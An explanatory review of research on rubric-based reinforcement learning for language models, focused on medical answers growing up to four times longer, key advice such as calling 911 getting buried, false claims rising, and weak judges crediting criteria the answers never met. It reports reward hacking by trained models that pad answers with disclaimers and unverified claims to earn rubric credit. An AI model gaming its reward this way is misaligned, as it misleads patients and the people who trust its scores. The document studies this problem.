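# Longer answers and buried answers in reinforcement learning with rubric rewards, 2024–2026

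## Why can a reward that counts checklist items make answers longer?

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on questions that have no single checkable answer, such as what a parent should do about a feverish baby. A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece by probabilities it learned from a large body of writing. Reinforcement learning adjusts those probabilities. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and the training program makes the better-scoring kind of answer more likely. In mathematics the score can come from an answer key, and in programming from a set of tests. Medical advice has neither, so researchers use a rubric, a list of criteria, often with weights, for checking an answer. A second language model, the training judge, decides which criteria the answer meets, and a formula turns its verdicts into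 a single number, the reward.

One rubric in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is for grading answers to a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. Using the right formula has a weight of 5, recommending about 150 milliequivalents also has 5, explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first has 4, and saying what the patient's base deficit indicates has 2. A language model wrote this rubric from a reference answer. Most training rubrics are written this way because experts' time is expensive.

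### One training step

Most of the training runs discussed here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath* for mathematical reasoning. In each step, the model answers a question several times, with some randomness so that the answers differ. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical and other rubrics, sampled eight. For each answer, the training judge marks every criterion in the rubric yes or no, and the formula adds up the weights of those marked yes.

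The program then compares the answers within each group, which gives the method its name. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Because the advantage is relative, a poor answer is still reinforced if the others in its group were worse. GRPO limits how far one update can move the model, and many runs add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model (a KL penalty). The program then repeats the step with new questions, usually hundreds of times.

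Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward for one answer as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. A negative weight marks something undesirable, say a dangerous dose, and the answer earns that weight by avoiding it. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however many criteria a rubric has.

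Other studies treat negative weights slightly differently. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* subtracts them from the sum, divides by the total of the positive weights alone and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. With an invented rubric weighted 5, 3 and −2, an answer that meets the five-point criterion but also commits the fault weighted −2 scores 5/10 = 0.5 under Mahmoud and colleagues' formula and (5−2)/8 = 0.375 under this one. A blank answer scores 0.2 under Mahmoud and colleagues' formula and 0 under this one.

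In another invented example, a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. A short answer meets three of them, including the key advice to go to an emergency department now, and scores 0.3. A long answer covers hydration, fever medicine, what to pack, when to ring the family doctor and two other things on the list, but leaves out the emergency department. It meets six criteria and scores 0.6. If the other two answers in the group score 0.4 and 0.3, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.12. The long answer then has an advantage of about +1.6 and the short one about −0.8. The update pushes the model towards the long answer, which a doctor would like least because it leaves out the key advice.

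### Where length comes in

The formula has no term for length, so a 200-word answer and a 2,000-word answer that meet the same criteria earn the same reward. Any pressure towards longer text therefore has to be indirect.

A reward that counts checklist items can make answers longer because each criterion contributes to it separately. The reward a model can expect is a weighted sum of its chances of meeting each criterion. Another paragraph that might meet one more criterion raises that sum, and it can lower the sum only by breaking a criterion the answer would otherwise have met. That risk depends on what the criteria ask for. A presence-based criterion asks the answer to include something, such as a fact, a warning or a format, while an absence-based criterion asks it to avoid something, such as a false claim. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 rubric items from 500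 prompts and found 90.2% of the weight on presence-based criteria and 8.6% on absence-based ones. In the data they trained on, every weight was positive, so no criterion subtracted from the reward. Adding text could therefore raise the reward on far more of the weight than it could lower it.

The criteria also differ in difficulty, but the reward does not account for this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the example of a correct triage decision (how urgently the person needs care, and where) and a reminder to stay hydrated. If both carry equal weight, the model gains as much from the reminder, which it can produce easily, as from the decision, which it often gets wrong. This is an argument about the objective, and the paper does not prove that training will follow it. The researchers also tested the reward without any training, by editing the starting model's answers to 300 clinical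 cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analysing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation took away 0.9, about the size of the change from a harmless paraphrase.

Judging instructions can make it even easier to earn credit for a mention. Mahmoud and colleagues' prompt tells the judge that when a criterion lists examples after "such as" or "including", an answer needs only one of them to meet it. This is sensible for marking an exam, since no good answer contains every example, but it also means that a passing mention can earn the criterion's full weight.

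Answers don't have to get longer under such a reward. A rubric can include a criterion about length, and the same judge prompt uses "Is overly verbose" as its example of a criterion that describes something undesirable. But length is then only one item among many, so a model still gains reward if a longer answer is penalized for length but meets two more criteria of the same weight. Growth also depends on how long the starting model's answers already were, and on whether the model can meet more criteria by replacing weak sentences instead of adding new ones.

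### A sum of verdicts, or one verdict on the whole list

Gunjal and colleagues named two ways to turn a checklist into a reward. Explicit aggregation, also called additive aggregation, is the procedure described so far, with separate verdicts and a weighted sum. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole checklist with the answer and gives one overall rating (from 1 to 10 in their runs), which the program rescales to between 0 and 1.

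The explicit version from Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. An answer that misses an essential point can therefore make up the whole loss with one important point and one optional point. Weights reduce the problem in the invented example above but don't remove it. With implicit aggregation, a judge gives one overall rating and can mark an answer down heavily because the key advice is missing or hard to find. Whether it does so depends on the judge model, and there is no formula to inspect. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall with implicit aggregation. They called fixed weighted sums potentially brittle but easier to interpret, and left the choice to practitioners. In later experiments that held the criteria fixed, changing the aggregation considerably affected whether answers kept the main advice.

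### Length bias before rubrics

Training made answers longer well before anyone used rubrics. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with pairs of answers and a record of which answer in each pair people preferred. A reward model learns to predict those preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied how much of the gain in reward during training came from longer answers. They used three sources of preferences: human annotators, upvotes on technical forums and a synthetic procedure. With the human annotators' preferences, training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (pieces of text, mostly words or parts of words). They then grouped answers of similar length and measured how much of the gain in reward remained within each group. It was 2% for the human-annotated questions,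 27% for the synthetic conversations and 53% for the technical forum, though answers there were near the length limit before training began. They also replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a longer target length. On the human-annotated questions, simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% when the real reward model was used. They acknowledge that rewarding length may be legitimate, because longer answers can be more informative.

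Language models used as judges also tend to favor longer answers, even without training on a particular set of preferences. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) had a judge compare GPT-4 answers written under different prompts with the model's standard answers. The answers won 22.9% of comparisons when the prompt asked for concision and 64.3% when it asked for as much detail as possible. A statistical correction that estimates the result at equal length narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

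Rubrics arrived in 2025 partly to address a problem with preference-based reward models, which Gunjal and colleagues said overfit superficial features such as response length. They proposed explicit criteria as a middle ground between such models and answer keys. The same month, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) argued for using checklists in instruction following. It trained on pairs of answers ranked by the checklist and did not use GRPO. In early runs, models sometimes produced an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added a requirement to every checklist, at the maximum weight, that the response address the request directly without excessive or off-topic information. Since then, Mahmoud and colleagues, among others, have found that rubric rewards can also make answers much longer, with more factual claims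 and more incorrect ones.

### HealthBench

Much of the evidence comes from HealthBench, a benchmark that Arora and colleagues published in 2025. It consists of 5,000 medical conversations, each with its own criteria written by physicians, about 48,000 in all. Most criteria add points, for instance for advising the user to see a professional, but some subtract them, for instance for listing a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal. As Mahmoud and colleagues describe the scoring, a language model adds up the points of every criterion that an answer meets, including the negative ones, and divides by the total of the positive points. An answer that earns 15 of 20 positive points but loses 5 for an error scores 10/20, or 0.5.

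HealthBench calculates its score in nearly the same way as the training reward, and its criteria also mostly reward the presence of content in an answer, which carries 76.1% of their weight. A model that has learned in training to include checklist items should therefore do well on HealthBench, whether or not its answers have become more useful to a patient.

HealthBench also has a separate set of consensus criteria, which practising clinicians wrote. They measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept these criteria out of training and used them as a second measure. It calls the score on the detailed, question-specific criteria *coverage* and the score on the consensus criteria *appropriateness*. A language model graded both, so neither score is a clinician's judgment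 of the answers.

### What counts as length, and what the added text might be

Studies report answer length in characters, including spaces and punctuation, or in tokens, which average about four characters each in English. Limits on answer length are always in tokens, and a low limit can hide growth in length. Mahmoud and colleagues stopped answers at 2,000 tokens, or about 8,000 characters, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* allowed 8,192 tokens.

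Some models write out their reasoning before the final answer. Readers usually see only the final answer, so the total length of a model's output is a poor measure of how much they have to read. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* ran its models with reasoning switched off, so the lengths it reports are for answers alone.

Suppose final answers have doubled in length. If the added text is accurate, relevant and helpful to the reader, people or models who compare the earlier, shorter answers with the longer ones without seeing the rubric should tend to prefer the longer ones, and cutting the additions should make those answers worse. However, a judge may favour an answer just for being long, a preference that Dubois and colleagues measured. Comparing answers of similar length, or correcting for length, helps with this problem.

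Padding is added text that earns reward or fills space without helping the reader, such as a third reminder to consult a doctor, or the name of a blood test without saying whether the patient needs it. Deleting padding might still lower the rubric score. When judges working without a rubric rate an answer as more complete but also repetitive and off the point, the answer probably contains a lot of padding.

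Dilution means that the main answer becomes harder to find, or goes missing, as other text is added around it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reproduces a reply to someone in an emergency in which the instruction to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters, more than a page in. The evidence for dilution is key advice that moves further down, or a falling score on criteria about the main decision while coverage rises. Twenty true and relevant facts will bury an instruction as well as twenty useless ones. Cutting the surrounding text makes buried advice easier to find, but it doesn't fix an answer in which the model never gave the advice.

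## How much longer did medical answers become during training?

Two studies from 2026 give the average length of medical answers before and after rubric training. In most of their runs, the answers ended up 1.7 to just over 4 times as long as at the start.

### Growth under a weak and a strong judge

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published a study in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used 12,519 medical questions for training and 1,391 for testing. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection generated by language models. The model went through the training questions five times and wrote 16 answers to each question on every pass, about a million answers in total. Training included a small KL penalty.

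The researchers trained the model on these questions twice, changing only the training judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from the same company. To test the judges, the researchers compared their verdicts on the starting model's answers with the majority vote of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The weak judge agreed with this panel on 82.9% of the medical criteria and the strong judge on 92.1%. The weak judge gave credit when the panel did not on 10.3% of criteria, compared with 4.8% for the strong judge.

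Answers grew to 4.1 times their original length under the weak judge and 2.8 times under the strong one. Mahmoud and colleagues also report that average length across 500 questions rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, or from roughly 350 words to 950. They don't say which judge these averages come from, but the ratio matches the strong-judge run.

The paper reports only the ratio for the weak-judge run. If that run also began at about 2,086 characters, as expected from the same starting model, it ended at around 8,500. Many answers may therefore have reached the 2,000-token limit, in which case the growth would have been larger without it.

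A generous judge could make answers longer because a model can earn credit by touching on many subjects without dealing with any of them properly. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and measured the share that all three panel models rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% under the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong judge. Across all runs, in about a third of these wrong credits, the criterion asked for two things and the judge accepted one. In about a fifth, the judge accepted text on the right topic that never made the required claim.

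That explanation fits the numbers, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether these errors caused the extra length. They also trained only one model per judge, with one random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run), so some of the gap between 4.1 and 2.8 could be luck. The science runs showed the same ordering, so luck is less likely to explain the whole gap.

### Length beside the HealthBench score

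The researchers also gave HealthBench questions to checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from the run whose answers reached 5,778 characters. Each checkpoint's number is the training step at which they saved it.

| Checkpoint | Average length (characters) | HealthBench score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 2,067 | 0.212 |
| 25 | 2,247 | 0.221 |
| 75 | 2,692 | 0.252 |
| 125 | 2,859 | 0.275 |
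| 175 | 3,037 | 0.278 |
| 225 | 3,126 | 0.293 |
| 275 | 3,254 | 0.300 |
| 325 | 3,339 | 0.305 |
| 375 | 3,400 | 0.314 |
| 425 | 3,470 | 0.313 |
| Last | 3,444 | 0.308 |

The starting model's answers were almost the same length on HealthBench as on questions like those used in training. After training, its answers were 2.8 times as long on the training-like questions, but only 1.7 times as long on HealthBench. Perhaps the model learned to write longer answers to a particular kind of question, and this carried over only partly to HealthBench's conversations.

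Length and score rose together for most of the run. Between the starting model and checkpoint 375, the average answer grew by 1,333 characters and the score rose by 0.102, or about 130 characters per 0.01 of score. Mahmoud and colleagues also used their own questions to compare answers to the same question at different points in training. Longer answers tended to meet more presence-based criteria (a correlation of about 0.5), but length was unrelated to how many absence-based criteria they met.

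Length and score seem to have levelled off at about the same time. The researchers describe the end of the run as a plateau in score while length continues to grow, but their figures show little growth. From checkpoint 375 to the last one, the average answer gained 44 characters, about 1%, and it got slightly shorter between the last two checkpoints. The fall in score from 0.314 to 0.308 is also small. Two neighbouring checkpoints differed by about as much when the researchers scored the strong-judge run separately on 1,000 HealthBench questions.

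If length had kept climbing while the score stayed flat, the added text would have earned no further credit on average. That wouldn't make it padding, since some of it might help a reader in a way that no criterion covers, and credit gained on some questions can cancel penalties on others. The rising part of the run is just as ambiguous, because HealthBench mostly rewards answers for including content.

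In the weak-judge run, the HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues don't give the answer lengths at those checkpoints, so it is unclear whether answers kept growing as the score fell.

### From 3,000 characters to nearly 12,000

The longest answers come from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026), called the ProRubric study here after the reward it proposes. The study trained two newer Alibaba models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, separately on medicine, writing, dialogue and science, and repeated the main runs with three seeds. A standard run lasted 300 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight answers per question, or about 154,000 answers. The medical questions and rubrics again came from RubricHub. The training judge was Doubao-mini, a ByteDance model, and the main runs had no KL penalty.

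Training with additive aggregation lengthened the 4B model's average medical answer from about 3,000 characters (roughly 500 words) to 11,700 (roughly 2,000 words). Short questions got long answers too. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," one trained model replied with 10,890 characters. The researchers also tested RuscaRL, a method from Zhou and colleagues that shows the model parts of the rubric during training and gradually removes them. RuscaRL keeps the additive reward, and its answers averaged 11,900 characters. The study reports average medical lengths for the 4B model but not the 8B one.

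All this happened even though the training program already cut the reward for very long answers. For an answer of $L$ tokens, with $L$ between 4,096 and the limit of 8,192, the deduction was

$$0.5 \times \frac{L-4096}{4096}$$

An answer of 6,144 tokens therefore lost 0.25, a large deduction from a rubric reward that runs from 0 to 1. But the average answer was 11,700 characters, or about 2,900 tokens at four characters per token, and the penalty began only at about 16,000 characters. It discouraged the very longest answers but did not affect typical ones.

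The researchers then kept the same questions and changed how the reward used the criteria. This affected length less than one would expect if separate credit for each criterion were the main cause of growth. With implicit aggregation (one overall rating), answers still averaged 10,700 characters. When the researchers sorted the criteria into groups and gave credit only if an answer met every criterion in a group, the average was 10,400. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a broader requirement with a condition under which the answer fails, and its answers averaged 9,800. A version with a single requirement for the whole checklist averaged 9,600.

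Answers more than tripled in length even when the reward didn't add up scores for separate criteria. Additive aggregation makes the growth somewhat worse, but it can't be the whole explanation. A rubric with a long list of wanted content may be enough to make a model write longer answers. The judge's bias towards longer answers could also contribute, but the study doesn't separate the two effects.

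Changing the rubric weights didn't shorten the answers either. After the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the reward for formatting and duplicate items, and penalized needless tests, answers were 12,400 characters long, slightly longer than before. Small KL penalties also left them above 12,000. A much stronger penalty held them to 4,100 but considerably reduced how much the model learned.

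### Scores without lengths

Other reports on medical rubric training are harder to use for measuring changes in length because their main results are scores. In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on medical dialogues, using rubrics that a language model generated from similar HealthBench cases. With their largest training set, the model's score on HealthBench-Hard, a selection of 1,000 difficult cases, rose from 7.0 to 37.3 out of 100. The main results table lists up to 13 scores per model but does not include answer length.

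The completeness score rose from 0.8 to 48.9, while the communication quality score fell from 57.5 to 42.1. Much longer answers could explain both changes, but so could answers of the same length that were badly organized or full of jargon. The number of characters can't be calculated from these scores.

The main table in *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also doesn't show how much longer answers became. The researchers first trained a model to imitate a stronger one that could see the rubric, and then used rubric-based RL. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained this way scored 0.673 on held-out HealthBench questions, compared with 0.583 after RL alone. They penalized overlong answers during RL, and a separate chart plots response length against score for their models and public ones.

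*Baichuan-M2* (2025), a report on a medical model, reports that rubric training tends to make answers "cover everything" and makes them more work to read. In response, the developers added a reward for brevity that applied only once an answer was good enough.

In the HealthBench checkpoints from Mahmoud and colleagues, answer length and score rose together for most of the training run. The score alone doesn't show how much longer the answers became. The ProRubric study reports that OpenAI now penalizes longer answers in its own HealthBench evaluations.

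### The medical figures side by side

The table below lists the average answer lengths from the two studies that report them. The growth figures for the ProRubric study are calculated from its rounded lengths.

| Study | Training run | Questions | Training limit (tokens) | Start (characters) | End (characters) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Additive, weak judge | RubricHub | 2,000 | not given | not given | 4.1× |
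| Mahmoud and colleagues | Additive, apparently strong judge | RubricHub | 2,000 | 2,086 | 5,778 | 2.8× |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Same checkpoints as the row above | HealthBench | 2,000 | 2,067 | 3,444 | 1.7× |
| ProRubric study | Additive | HealthBench | 8,192 | 3,000 | 11,700 | 3.9× |
| ProRubric study | RuscaRL | HealthBench | 8,192 | 3,000 | 11,900 | 4.0× |
| ProRubric study | Additive, changed weights | HealthBench | 8,192 | 3,000 | 12,400 | 4.1× |
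| ProRubric study | Additive, small KL penalties | HealthBench | 8,192 | 3,000 | 12,300–12,700 | 4.1–4.2× |
| ProRubric study | Additive, strong KL penalty | HealthBench | 8,192 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 1.4× |
| ProRubric study | Additive, half the token limit | HealthBench | 4,096 | 3,000 | 6,800 | 2.3× |
| ProRubric study | Implicit | HealthBench | 8,192 | 3,000 | 10,700 | 3.6× |
| ProRubric study | Grouped criteria, all must hold | HealthBench | 8,192 | 3,000 | 10,400 | 3.5× |
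| ProRubric study | ProRubric | HealthBench | 8,192 | 3,000 | 9,800 | 3.3× |
| ProRubric study | ProRubric with partial credit | HealthBench | 8,192 | 3,000 | 11,500 | 3.8× |
| ProRubric study | ProRubric with one requirement | HealthBench | 8,192 | 3,000 | 9,600 | 3.2× |

The table does not show that the study with 3.9-fold growth had a worse reward than the one with 1.7-fold growth, because growth also depends on the limit on answer length. Both figures are for HealthBench answers from Qwen models trained on RubricHub rubrics. But the model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained was limited to 2,000 tokens, which would not normally fit an answer of 11,700 characters, so it had no chance to learn to write one. Limits differ in other studies too. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), which used HealthBench for training, set a limit of 6,144 tokens.

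A length limit can shorten answers that would have fitted under it. When ProRubric halved its limit to 4,096 tokens, the average answer shrank from about 2,900 tokens to 1,700. One possible reason is that an answer cut off in the middle misses the criteria its ending would have met, so the model learns to keep its answers well below the limit.

The starting models also differ. Before any rubric training, Qwen3-4B already wrote about 3,000 characters per HealthBench answer, not far below the 3,444 that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached at the end of its training. Adding the same 1,500 characters to each model's starting length would make Qwen3-4B's answers 1.5 times as long and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 1.7 times as long. The choice of questions matters at least as much, since answers from the same checkpoints grew to 1.7 times their starting length on some questions and 2.8 times on others.

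The amount of training doesn't explain the difference in any simple way. Mahmoud and colleagues' model wrote over six times as many training answers as the standard ProRubric-study run, yet its answers lengthened less on HealthBench. Their small KL penalty probably doesn't explain the difference either, because penalties of similar size didn't shorten answers in the ProRubric study, although the two training programs may apply them differently. The training judges and learning rates also differed, and nobody has changed these one at a time between the two set-ups.

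Both studies in this table report length in characters, so units are a smaller problem. Comparing these lengths with the limits requires converting them to tokens, which is only approximate because the number of characters per token varies with the language, medical vocabulary and formatting.

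## What was the added text made of?

In the medical run with the strong judge, the average answer grew by about 3,700 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at which kinds of criteria the longer answers had begun to meet and counted factual claims, but they didn't sort the added text sentence by sentence. Judging by both measures, much of it was medical content, along with a good deal of standard safety advice and a growing number of mistakes.

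### Facts, lists and disclaimers

The researchers had a language model sort the criteria, about 26 per question, into categories. The first five categories in the table are presence-based and the last two are absence-based. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, and 1.1% of the weight fitted neither group. "Start" and "End" give the share of each category's weight that answers earned before and after training, and the changes are in percentage points.

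| Category | Example of a criterion | Weight | Start | End | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Specific assertion | States that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy | 49.4% | 21% | 34% | +12.5 | +8.6 |
| List of items | Lists at least three symptoms | 17.9% | 28% | 46% | +18.1 | +10.7 |
| Topic mention | Discusses treatment options | 3.3% | 35% | 58% | +23.4 | +8.6 |
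| Safety disclaimer | Advises the user to consult a healthcare provider first | 8.4% | 26% | 60% | +34.9 | +10.8 |
| Style | Uses language a layperson can understand | 11.3% | 54% | 60% | +5.7 | +1.2 |
| Verified correctness | Contains no medically incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36% | 39% | +2.9 | +4.7 |
| Constraint | Does not make up eligibility criteria | 5.0% | 59% | 53% | −6.3 | −4.5 |

Overall, answers went from earning 27.6% of the presence-based weight to 42.5%. On absence-based criteria they slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%.

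Each category's contribution to the higher score is its weight multiplied by its change. Of the 13.5-point total rise, specific assertions account for about 6.2 points, lists for 3.2 and safety disclaimers for 2.9. Topic mentions and style added less than a point each. Most of the gain therefore came from facts that the rubric required, but safety disclaimers supplied over a fifth of it with only 8.4% of the weight. Their shares of the added words could be quite different from these shares of the score. One sentence about seeing a doctor can meet a disclaimer criterion, while explaining why blood becomes more dilute in pregnancy may take a paragraph.

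Some disclaimers are useful. The starting model earned only a quarter of the weight for safety advice, and some patients will have needed the advice it left out. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that boilerplate can meet these criteria, but they don't report how many of the new disclaimers suited the case. Each criterion also counts only once, so repeating a reminder to see a doctor earns nothing extra unless the rubric includes the same requirement twice in different words.

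On HealthBench, where absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight, the changes were similar but smaller. Answers earned 49.3% of the presence-based weight, up from 40.6%, while their share of the absence-based weight stayed at about 71%. The model never trained on these physician-written criteria, so it had learned more than how to satisfy one set of machine-written rubrics.

In both sets of questions, the absence-based total barely changed because answers did slightly better on criteria for correct content but broke more of the constraints on what an answer must not contain.

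### Counting claims

Meeting a criterion about a fact doesn't guarantee that the rest of the answer is true, so Mahmoud and colleagues also counted the factual claims and how many of them were incorrect. They don't explain how they extracted the claims, although they promise in the main text to do so in an appendix. The procedure was probably similar to the one in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with five of the same authors. There, a language model listed each distinct, verifiable medical claim in an answer, then marked each one as correct, incorrect or fabricated.

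An invented answer might read, "Paracetamol can bring down a fever. A fever is often a sign of infection. Aspirin is also safe for babies." The last of these three claims is false, so the answer has one wrong claim and an error rate (the share of claims that are wrong) of one third.

### Comparing each question with itself

Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know whether answers that met more criteria also contained more errors. A correlation is a number from −1 to +1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Calculating one correlation across all the questions and checkpoints can hide what happens during training, because hard questions tend to get answers that meet few criteria and contain many errors. Here is an invented example with two questions, each answered early and late in training.

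| Question | Checkpoint | Criteria met | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Easy | Early | 60% | 1 |
| Easy | Late | 80% | 3 |
| Hard | Early | 10% | 6 |
| Hard | Late | 30% | 8 |

On each question, the later answer meets more criteria and makes two more errors. Yet across all four rows, the correlation between criteria met and errors is −0.72, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Mahmoud and colleagues report either no correlation or a negative one in their own pooled data.

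Their remedy is to compare each question only with itself. For question $i$ at checkpoint $t$, they take each measurement $x_{i,t}$ and subtract that question's average over all checkpoints:

$$\tilde{x}_{i,t} = x_{i,t} - \bar{x}_i$$

In the example, answers to the easy question meet 70% of the criteria and contain two wrong claims on average. The early answer is therefore 10 percentage points and one error below average, and the late answer is 10 percentage points and one error above. Answers to the hard question average 20% and seven errors, but the differences from average are the same, so the correlation is now +1.

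The next table gives the correlations Mahmoud and colleagues found with this method. The length figures come from 500 questions at eight checkpoints, and the claim figures come from 200 of those questions. For HealthBench, they used 200 questions at 11 checkpoints, and their tables give no correlations with length.

| Criteria met | Length | Total claims | Wrong claims | Error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
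| Presence-based | +0.525 | +0.439 | +0.204 | −0.008 |
| Absence-based | −0.005 | +0.004 | −0.078 | −0.122 |
| Presence-based, HealthBench | – | +0.166 | +0.071 | −0.013 |
| Absence-based, HealthBench | – | +0.020 | −0.053 | −0.082 |

Answers that met more presence-based criteria than usual for their question also tended to be longer and to contain more claims, including more wrong ones. The squared correlation, which is the share of variation two quantities have in common, is about 28% for length but only 4% for wrong claims. On HealthBench, it is under 3% even for total claims.

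The error rate was practically unrelated to presence-based criteria. If an early answer makes 10 claims, two of them wrong, and a later answer to the same question makes 25, five of them wrong, the error rate is 20% both times. But the patient reads five false statements instead of two. The number may matter more to the patient than the rate, since a false statement about a dose can do harm however many true statements surround it.

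The correlation only measures whether the error rate moved together with the criteria met, so it doesn't show that the rate stayed the same throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the error rate on HealthBench as generally non-decreasing.

They also call the longer answers "claim-denser", but their correlations, which use the number of claims per answer, don't establish this. An answer with twice as many claims in twice as much text is no denser. Judges who never saw the rubric rated the later answers as more complete but much less concise, which doesn't suggest denser writing either.

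The criteria meant to catch errors mostly failed to do so. The score for verified correctness had almost no correlation with the number of wrong claims (+0.039), and the score for constraints had only a weak negative one (−0.141). Verified correctness carries only 3.6% of the weight, or about one criterion per question if its criteria have typical weights, so its scores are noisy. Still, a model that added false claims during training seems to have lost very little reward for it.

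### When the error rate rose

Rezaei and colleagues trained the same starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, and audited answers to 300 HealthBench questions. The average answer went from 15.8 claims to 38.4, and the share of false claims rose from 30.5% to 45.1%.

That works out to roughly five false claims per answer before training and 17 after. If the original claims kept their error rate, more than half of the added claims were false. False claims are worse than padding because they misinform readers who trust them.

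The paper also audited a model trained with its own method, which uses no judge and teaches the model to imitate what the starting model would write if it could see the rubric. This model's answers averaged 25.8 claims, of which 35.1% were false. Both kinds of training added content and errors, but the run with the weak judge added far more of each.

The weak judge may explain much of the difference from the flat correlation above, which appears to come from the run with the strong judge. The two results also measure different things, since the earlier one is a correlation with the criteria met and this one is a change between before and after training. Rezaei and colleagues write that, in the earlier paper, longer answers had a higher rate of false claims even with a stronger judge. This is a stronger claim than that paper's published correlations support, because they link meeting more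 criteria to more false claims but not to a higher rate.

Language models extracted and checked the claims in this audit, which Rezaei and colleagues treat only as supporting evidence. A false-claim rate of 30.5% before any rubric training is high, so the checker may have been strict. If it was especially strict with detailed claims, and longer answers contain more of them, some of the rise could come from the checker's strictness.

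### What the correlations leave open

Subtracting each question's average removes differences between questions, but it leaves any change that all questions share during training. In the invented example, the whole correlation of +1 comes from such a change, because both questions gain 20 points and two errors between the early checkpoint and the late one. Subtracting each checkpoint's average as well would leave no variation to correlate. Any two quantities that rise during training will tend to correlate under this method, even if neither affects the other. If the model had also started using more bold headings, their number would probably correlate with wrong claims too.

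The absence-based criteria are a weak control. The share of their weight that answers earned had no relationship with length, but it also barely changed during training, so it had almost no trend to share with length. Answers improved over training in six categories, and all six correlate positively with length, from +0.068 for verified correctness to +0.421 for safety disclaimers. Constraints, the only category in which answers got worse, has a correlation of −0.087. This pattern could result from a shared trend or from a real tendency for longer answers to meet more criteria.

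A cleaner test would compare several answers to the same question from the same checkpoint, so that neither the question nor the stage of training differs. GRPO produces such groups at every step, but Mahmoud and colleagues don't report this comparison. They call their results correlational and suggest experiments that reweight the categories or add criteria against specific faults. The ProRubric study tried something similar. It tripled the weight of critical criteria and penalized needless tests, and the model's answers stayed as long as before.

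Some later work omits this caution. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) presents the same figures under the heading "Mechanism" and states that the model exploits presence-based criteria by writing longer answers with more claims. The figures are consistent with this explanation, but nobody has yet shown that changing the share of presence-based criteria changes answer length.

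### Credit for content that was not there

So far the question has been whether the added text was true. Another is whether it contained what the criteria asked for. Mahmoud and colleagues use the term exploitation rate for the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject, and they count each criterion by its weight:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in R_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \in C_t} w_c}$$

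$C_t$ is the set of criteria, across all questions, that the training judge credits at checkpoint $t$ but did not credit at the previous checkpoint. $R_t$ is the subset of $C_t$ that the whole panel rejects, and $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$. Suppose the training judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one with a weight of 3. The exploitation rate is then 3/10, or 30%.

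The science runs had higher rates than the medical ones. Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 63% to 75% in science and from 39% to 65% in medicine. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 19% and 28% in science and between 15% and 21% in medicine. Mahmoud and colleagues also used the weak judge to train models with 14 and 32 billion parameters on the medical questions. These models' rates also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

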